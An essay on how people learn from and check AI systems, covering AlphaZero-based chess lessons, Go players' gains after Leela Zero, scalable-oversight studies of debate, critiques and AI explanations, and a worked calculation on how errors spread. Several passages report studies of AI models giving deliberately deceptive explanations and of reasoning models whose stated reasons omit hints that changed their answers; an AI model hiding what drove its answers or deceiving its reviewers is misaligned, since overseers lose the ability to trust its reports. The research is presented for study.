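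The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer and was initially right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting a right answer earned four cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also have the object checked, which earned and cost nothing. Always accepting therefore earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and the only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong (all the blue squares, for example).

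Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only, and their earnings rose. For others, Marvin started to fail on objects it had previously got right. What these players had learned about the old version now lost them money, and they did worse than people whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent. Yet after the update, even someone who accepted every answer would have earned a cent per round on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1).

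Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model better, but the compatibility scores were between 0.40 and 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right.

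Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new model during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. In the researchers' simulations, a moderate penalty made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a heavy one reduced accuracy. An insurer that rents a language model, however, usually has no say in how the provider trains it. It can keep the labelled claims it used to build the lessons and run each new version on them. If the system now misses forged receipts more or less often, the insurer needs to update the lesson.

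The players in the game saw after every round whether they had won, so they could learn Marvin's new weaknesses. A reviewer who rarely finds out how her claims turned out could keep applying an outdated lesson for years. Lessons about the domain don't go out of date when the model changes. For example, people who invent a hotel stay will probably still leave out details of the room in their reviews.

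## Go and chess players learning from stronger programs

Teachers can normally correct a lesson that an AI system helped to write, because they know the subject better than the students do. But in Go and chess, the strongest programs now outplay everyone who could check them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, usually with the formula 1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400)) for the weaker player's expected score. By this formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

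### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Chess players usually learn from such programs by asking about particular positions or looking for patterns in their games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, argue that this limits what people find, because they look through the ideas they already have. The researchers searched the network itself instead:

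1. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one lacked.
2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected. At each step t of a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z⁺ₜ for the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for a rejected one. A program looked for a list of weights v with v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step, while keeping the sum of the weights' sizes as small as possible. This v is the candidate concept, a direction in the network's activity.
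3. They collected other positions in which the same v separated AlphaZero's choice from a rejected line.
4. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. The student had to be a version that chose the same move as the teacher less than 20 per cent of the time. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
5. They checked whether they could rebuild v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

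For step 2, suppose the activity were three numbers, (5, 2, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 2, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) separate the two lines, giving 5 for the chosen one and 3 for the rejected one. Keeping the weights small makes most of them zero, which helps isolate a single idea. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Step 4 is in effect an unaided post-test for a neural network. It also had a sensible comparison group, students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, who improved less. But the test counted AlphaZero's own move as the right answer, so both good ideas and mistakes that AlphaZero made consistently could pass.

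The novelty filter is less convincing, because a pattern may be rare in grandmasters' games when they know it but avoid it. Schut and colleagues themselves point out that people play to exploit an opponent's limited time or energy, while AlphaZero plays for the best move.

### Puzzles for four world champions

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and nobody told them what the concepts were.

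| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the puzzles illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a weakness beside Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces and had the better position. White would have been losing if the pawn had not moved. A strong player who follows this line can see the purpose of the first bishop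 move, although no one has put it into words.

Schut and colleagues left out verbal explanations because generated descriptions can be flawed. The players saw lines from AlphaZero's actual search, so the material was faithful, but they had to find the idea themselves. The researchers wrote their own descriptions for the article, but warn that these may not fully capture the concepts.

The study had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, or that studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts. The players could have raised their scores without learning any particular concept, simply by learning that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with champions, who routinely look for non-obvious moves. They could have tested it with a group that studied random AlphaZero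 positions, as they did for the neural networks. Differences in difficulty between the two random sets of puzzles could also have affected scores as low as these.

The evidence for a gain is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 correct answers. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. If the standard error is close to that minimum, the average gain is still more than two standard errors above zero. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

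### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players and comes from tournaments. Tournament players normally have no help from a program, so each game works as a post-test.

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professionals could then study its moves, including those from 50 games it had played against itself, but DeepMind never released the program. In October 2017, other developers released Leela Zero, a strong program that anybody could run. Teaching tools such as Lizzie displayed its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how play might continue. Players could also enter a position from one of their own games, try a different move and see how much it lowered their estimated chance of winning.

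Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used these two dates to ask when players improved. They had Leela Zero judge 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they calculated:

gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

Leela Zero estimates both chances of winning. If its own move would leave the player with a 55 per cent chance and the player's move leaves 51.5 per cent, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, which was about the average. A smaller gap means a better move.

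Winners had smaller gaps than losers (3.43 vs. 3.88 points), so the measure is somewhat related to winning. This partly addresses the worry that it rewards players for imitating the program whether or not they play better.

The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed clearly once Leela Zero and the tools were available, but almost entirely in each player's first 50 or so moves. Players showed no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140, where they fell furthest behind the program. Shin and colleagues suggest that these positions may be too complex and vary too much between games for players to learn general principles from them.

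Players doing military service were a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, during which professionals play at most one tournament a month and have little chance to study with a program. The table shows how the gap changed for players with access to the AI material and for players in the army. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Period | Material available | Change in gap relative to soldiers | 95% interval |
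|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | AlphaGo's moves | −0.08 points | −0.34 to 0.18 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | Programs showing evaluations and continuations | −0.28 points | −0.46 to −0.09 |

Players who served in the army in 2015, before any of these programs existed, showed no significant decline relative to other players, which suggests that army service itself did not make people play worse.

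Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned only when they could see the program's "reasoning process" and not just its actions. The timing supports this, but the comparison with soldiers can't establish it, because the interval for the first period includes an effect as large as the one in the second. Leela Zero also changed several things at once: players got evaluations, an unlimited supply of positions, including their own mistakes, and more than two years to study them. The tools display numbers and moves rather than reasons in the ordinary sense, so the player has to work out why one move is better than another.

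The chess champions apparently learned from moves alone, which seems to conflict with the Go result. But they had just tried to solve each position themselves, and then saw continuations that the researchers had selected to illustrate one idea. Go players studying records of AlphaGo's games could see what it had played, but not what would have happened if it had played the move they preferred.

### Did the Go players just memorise moves?

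*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using KataGo, another strong program, to rate their quality. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's openings, so the researchers looked at moves for which that would not have worked:

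- About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice. These moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that appeared in no earlier game. Quality still improved in moves 21 to 50.
- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

These tests can miss some memorised moves. Programs display several good candidates, so a player who had memorised the second-best move would count as differing from KataGo. Local patterns of stones also recur in otherwise new games, so a player could still use memorised moves there. But together the tests make it unlikely that memory explains all of the improvement.

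Players also left known sequences earlier. Until 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, but afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse. So players got better at handling positions their predecessors had never faced, which is what good teaching should achieve.

In a separate analysis of 749,190 moves, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that the gain Choi's team measured levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

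Bilalić and colleagues found no such jump in chess when they compared 11.6 million moves by elite players with the best programs' recommendations. Decisions improved fairly steadily over four decades, and the new neural network programs of the late 2010s had not significantly affected the best players by 2021. (The article's introduction claims a marked improvement at that time, which contradicts its abstract.) Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had changed his style, but that doesn't show that he played better.

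A likely reason for the difference is that chess players already had excellent programs to learn from. By the early 2000s, top players said they could no longer beat the best programs on an ordinary PC, whereas Go professionals had nothing comparable until 2017. A new program may help experts most when it is the first to play better than they do.

### What games have that most oversight lacks

A false lesson is easier to detect in Go or chess than in an insurer's training course. Suppose a Go player studies a program's games and wrongly concludes that an early invasion of the corner is always good. When they try it, the program shows their chance of winning fall, and they can play on to see which stones they lose. A player who thinks the program is mistaken can test that too, by playing their own move against it.

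Players would be slow to correct such errors from results alone. If a move lowers the chance of winning from 53.5 to 50 per cent, they would need roughly 800 games to distinguish the difference from luck (at two standard errors, 2 × 0.5 / √n = 0.035, so n ≈ 816). A program can estimate the difference in seconds. Its estimate deserves trust because the program developed it from the results of its own games and then beat the best human players. People could know that AlphaGo's moves were good without understanding them. If a program misjudges a position, playing the game out can still reveal the error, since the rules determine who has won.

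In much of their work, overseers don't get a clear result and can't try the alternative. A loan officer who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan. A child welfare worker who sends an investigator may change what happens to the child, so the outcome doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. A content moderator's decision may have no correct answer beyond what other moderators think. Someone who approves an AI system's plan for a power grid may wait years to learn whether it was sound, and won't see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

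Reviewing software is closer to Go because the reviewer can run the program, though tests reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for. Where overseers can't check results in any of these ways, it is also harder to establish that the AI is better than they are, so they have less reason to accept a lesson they can't understand.

### Checked proofs and readable proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof as strictly as the rules of a game, but passing the check doesn't teach anyone the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a particular kind of logical formula. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer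 check every step. Such a certificate justifies accepting one theorem, even for a reader who understands none of the argument. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumed that another OpenAI proof was correct, partly because of its Lean version, but needed time to digest it. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI proof so short on intuition that proving the result independently seemed easier than working the proof out. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote proofs that aimed at simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month after the first. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the proof. Someone who understands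 it can judge where else the method might work, which a reader could not learn from the certificate alone. Fortnow explains, for example, that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

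## People checking language-model answers with arguments and critiques

A computer can check an AI system's proof for a reader who can't follow it, but no program can check advice on contract law as strictly. Scalable oversight is research on how people can judge AI systems that know more or work faster than they do. Its standard experiment uses questions that experts have settled but most people can't answer. Non-experts judge a language model's answers with help, such as arguments for each side or a list of possible mistakes. The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can count how often the non-experts accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

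The judges' score has to be compared with the score of people working without help and with the model's own accuracy. If judges with help don't beat the model's accuracy, they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

### Questions on law, surgery and an invented language

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this kind. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, asked directly, got three of each person's four right. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

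For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then questioned GPT-3.5 and estimated again. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking about specific facts or restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments written by a language model, one for each option.

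| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation, no arguments | 69% |
| People after the conversation, arguments for both options | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The conversations helped, but participants as a whole scored 71 per cent, significantly less than they would have scored by copying the model. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

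People who had read both arguments were right more often on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, with no corresponding loss on the others. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so somebody needs to repeat it. Overall accuracy can hide such an effect, because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. If the whole difference between 69 and 73 per cent overall accuracy came from that quarter, people with arguments did 16 points better there, which would matter a great deal to an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

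The arguments seem to have worked by making people more reluctant to follow the model in general. The average change would take an undecided person to 83 per cent confidence in the model's answer without the arguments, and to 74 per cent with them. Recchia and colleagues had also predicted that the arguments would make people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but found no clear sign of this. People's probability estimates were also somewhat less accurate with the arguments, probably because the model was right three times in four, so doubting it was usually a mistake.

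Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. Another 40 participants, about one in five overall, caught the mistake by getting the model to contradict itself or by piecing together the answer from facts it supplied. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

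### Twenty minutes of online research

The second study gave people more time and other sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. GPT-4 had answered every question and given its reasoning, and 75 per cent of its answers were right. The freelancers estimated the probabilities before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI.

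GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up to test its answer. In one question, two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral differed by a single word, and the list included looking up what each word meant. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

People with the list got 73 per cent of the questions right and people without it 74 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The researchers then changed the instructions and offered $15 for each right answer, and the difference disappeared among the remaining 39 people.

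More worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than they had been right after reading it, even on the questions where it was wrong. The $15 bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one. An insurance reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming the plumber's address and the price of the pipe, neither of which shows whether the claim is honest.

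The study can't establish that bias was the cause, because search results may mislead everybody on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To rule this out, the researchers would need a large group who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They had only ten such people, who averaged 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else.

Those ten people's scores varied much more, from 50 to 90 per cent. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. In the group that saw answers but no list, the average score was close to GPT-4's own accuracy and the standard deviation was only four points, as one would expect if most people largely followed GPT-4's answers. Seeing a model's answer may help the worst judges but make the best ones less accurate, though ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

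### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone, both on multiple-choice exam questions and on questions about long texts. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the conversations to find out how people had achieved these better results.

On the exam questions, people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages to the model than people who reached the wrong one (an average of 4.5 vs. 5.6). The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 vs. 5.8). If cross-examining the model had helped, one might expect people who reached the right answer to have sent more messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

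This rule can get more answers right than either the person or the model alone, even though nobody judges an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and uses the model's answers for the other 60, of which 70 per cent are right. Together they get 82 right (40 + 0.7 × 60). If the model is also right on 70 per cent of the questions the person knows, it gets 70 right alone. But if it gets all 40 of those right, it gets 82 without the person. The advantage therefore shrinks as models improve on the questions people can answer.

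The number of messages is weak evidence for this account, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even when questioning the model is useful. The re-analysis also found no such pattern for the questions about long texts, where people using the model had also done better than the model alone. The re-analysis gives a good reason to doubt that the exam results showed skill at judging answers, but it doesn't explain all of the experiment's results.

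### Debates between two copies of a model

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when an opponent could expose its flaws.

Early tests of debate had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about long texts. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

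Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each with three short arguments. They might debate whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant judged one debate.

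The debates raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a significant improvement. Another group questioned a single AI adviser instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The researchers assigned the adviser the true statement half the time and the false one otherwise, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50 per cent. That score is much easier to beat than the one a judge would have got by always agreeing with the models in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, which chose their own answers and were right three times in four. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of oversight had helped human judges more than a leading model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

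A judge can also respond to how a debater argues rather than to what is true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Persuasive presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

The problem may also grow as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability, overseers did best in debate, but in every game they succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger.

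### Critiques of computer code

A critique is a list of possible flaws in an answer, so a reviewer can check each flaw separately. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code. They first paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model to write critiques that would get high ratings. Because the programmers knew about at least one real bug, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert.

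On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The model also caught more of the planted bugs than programmers who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also invented bugs, and longer critiques were more likely both to catch a real bug and to include an invented one. Programmers who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

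In one example, a program should open files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. According to the critique, files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can find out in a few minutes whether this problem is real or invented by creating a folder called "/safedir2" and trying to open a file in it with the program.

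This kind of error is fairly harmless, as in Fok and Weld's argument about answers that people can verify, though the time lost to it can add up. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person who read the critique agreed only 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. That is still useful, because second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of these answers.

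A list of flaws is better support for rejecting an answer than for accepting one. For example, someone who confirms one serious bug in a program has good reason to reject it. But if every bug on the list turns out to be imaginary, the program may still contain one that the critic missed.

McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques, not whether reviewers made better decisions about which code to accept. They used short pieces of code, but current models often work on large projects, where a bug may involve many files. No later published experiment seems to have repeated the test with human reviewers and current models.

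### Fact-checkers with a convincing wrong explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared a model's explanations with the sources as aids for checking ordinary factual claims. Their 80 participants each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. For each claim, ChatGPT read ten passages from Wikipedia, decided whether the claim was true and explained why. It was right about 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly with different kinds of help.

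| Help | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

Explanations and passages led to about the same overall accuracy (74 and 73 per cent), but people with explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. At these rates, explanations lead to higher overall accuracy than passages whenever the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. A better model would therefore make explanations look better, even though people would still be worse at catching its mistakes than if they had read the passages.

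Giving people the passages as well did not reliably solve the problem. Showing them arguments for both sides improved their accuracy when the verdict was wrong, as in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, but here it also lowered their accuracy when the verdict was right. One likely reason for the difference is that the fact-checkers saw only the two arguments, while participants in the Recchia study could still ask the model which answer it favoured.

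A later experiment on answering questions from a text had a similar result. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found that the participants who most trusted the AI and liked its explanations tended to do worst. But the AI was wrong half the time by design, so distrusting it was sensible.

*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that were deliberately deceptive, unlike those in the earlier experiments. Its 589 participants judged true and false news headlines. Deceptive explanations written by AI changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also did more to make people believe false headlines and doubt true ones than wrong AI verdicts given without a reason. The buildings experiment, by contrast, had found that a bad reason could make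 a right answer slightly less convincing.

Participants found the deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. Danry and colleagues conclude that people should learn logical reasoning. This would help with some errors, but a deceptive argument can be valid. An example is "Every claim with a misdated invoice is fraudulent, and this invoice is misdated, so this claim is fraudulent." The conclusion follows from the reasons, but the first reason is false. To reject the argument, the reviewer has to know that honest claims can include misdated invoices.

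People succeeded in similar ways in the other experiments. When the fact-checkers judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. People who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes often did so by getting it to contradict itself. People who know little about a subject seem able to notice when a text is inconsistent, but have much more difficulty when it is consistent and false. They will therefore have fewer chances to catch the mistakes of models that contradict themselves less often.

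### Reasons that omit what influenced the answer

The reasons a model gives can also be true and consistent but unfaithful. Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether these chains mention what actually influenced the answer. The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
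2. It gets the same question with a hint that favours one option, for example by playing on the model's tendency to agree with the user.
3. If the hint changes the model's answer, Young checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its cases, and the most faithful in 89.9 per cent. Hints that exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9 per cent. The exact rates depend on how acknowledgements are identified, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

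Which text the overseer reads also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an overseer who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

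Models may also acknowledge some influences much more readily than others. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An overseer therefore can't infer from a high rate for one kind of influence that a model acknowledges other kinds as often.

None of this affects the critique of the "/safedir" program, because the programmer can run the test no matter how the critic found the bug. Unfaithfulness becomes a problem when people treat the stated reasons as evidence about the model.

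Suppose an insurer's system flags a claim because an investigator wrote "probably fraud" in the file, but the system cites only a mismatched date and a missing receipt. The reviewer can confirm that both problems are real. However, she may think that the investigator and the system reached the same conclusion independently, and so count one opinion twice. If the system had mentioned the note, she would have known to judge the date and the receipt on their own merits.

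Unfaithful reasons would cause longer-lasting problems in a lesson about the system's weaknesses. Trainers who relied on the system's reports about itself would teach reviewers that it uses dates and receipts, and would miss its habit of agreeing with investigators. They could discover this habit by running the same claims with and without the investigators' notes, as Young did with the hints.

### Whether the judges learned anything

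These experiments mostly measured how accurate people were with help, or how good the critiques were. They can't show whether reading arguments or critiques made anyone better at judging later answers without that help. The study of 48 questions was the best suited to testing for improvement, because people worked on it for weeks and each person got the questions in a different random order. Comparing early questions with late ones could have shown whether people improved, but Recchia and colleagues do not report this comparison.

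Carro and colleagues came closest to an unaided post-test. After a debate about one statement, some participants answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They could answer correctly if they had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed.

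Participants got 58.4 per cent of these related questions right (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67 per cent), which was not significantly different from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, partly because this score was almost the same as the score on the statements people had just read about. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two scores ran from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, which is too wide to rule out a loss. The question also came straight after the debate, so even a clear result would not show what people remembered later.

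Recchia and colleagues tried to teach language models the methods of good human judges. After the first study, they gave GPT-3.5 each participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's strategy on new questions. No participant's strategy raised the model's accuracy by the ten points the researchers were looking for, though one raised it from 75 to 84.9 per cent. After the second study, they trained GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by the two people who had scored about 90 per cent without AI, but its answers did not improve. They don't report giving the records to other people to study, which would have tested whether people can learn the best judges' methods.

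## How an error in a rationale spreads under each use: a worked calculation

None of the experiments followed the same errors through both uses, but assumed numbers can illustrate how the damage would differ. Suppose an insurance reviewer judges 1,000 claims that an AI system has flagged or cleared. Each rationale she relies on has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong rationale has a 50% chance of turning a right verdict into a wrong one.

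### The same average with a different spread

If every claim comes with its own explanation, each verdict has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of being spoiled. Over 1,000 claims, an average of 50 verdicts will be spoiled. If the errors are independent, the variance is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 7, so the total will usually be between 36 and 64.

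Now suppose the reviewer has no explanations on the screen and works from 20 lessons, each of which governs 50 of the claims. On average two lessons are wrong, and each wrong one spoils 25 verdicts, so the average is again 50. But the variance now has two parts:

- The number of wrong lessons varies, with a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. Each wrong lesson costs 25 verdicts, so this contributes 25² × 1.8 = 1,125.
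- The number of verdicts that a wrong lesson spoils also varies, with a variance of 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5. With two wrong lessons on average, this contributes 25.

The total is 1,150, which gives a standard deviation of about 34. For N outputs, a probability p that a rationale is wrong, a probability q that a wrong one spoils a verdict, and m outputs per rationale, the general formulas are:

average = N × p × q

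variance = N × p × q × [1 − q + m × q × (1 − p)]

Setting m to 1 gives the result for separate explanations, and setting it to 50 gives the result for lessons. The average doesn't depend on m.

The variance for lessons is about 24 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio a design effect, and *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives it as 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Here n is 50 and ρ is about 0.47. In groups of 1,000, even a ρ of 0.01 more than triples the standard error.

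The reviewer with lessons has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 lessons are right and no verdict is spoiled. She also has about a 9 per cent chance of at least 100 spoiled verdicts, a number that is practically impossible with independent explanations.

### Twenty checks or a thousand

Suppose the training staff check every lesson before anyone uses it, and catch and correct 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The probability that a lesson is still wrong falls to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the average falls to 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 spoiled verdicts. The chance that at least one wrong lesson survives is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. The lessons therefore spoil no verdicts about two times in three, and an average of about 30 the rest of the time.

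| | Checks | Average spoiled verdicts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate explanations, unchecked | 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 20 lessons, unchecked | 0 | 50 | 34 |
| Separate explanations, all checked | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 20 lessons, all checked | 20 | 10 | 16 |

Checking only 20 of the 1,000 explanations would prevent less than one spoiled verdict on average. A lesson may take longer to check than an explanation. If an explanation takes two minutes, checking all 1,000 takes about 33 hours, which is enough time to spend 100 minutes on each of the 20 lessons. Checking all the lessons therefore takes less time than checking all the explanations if each lesson takes less than 50 times as long as an explanation.

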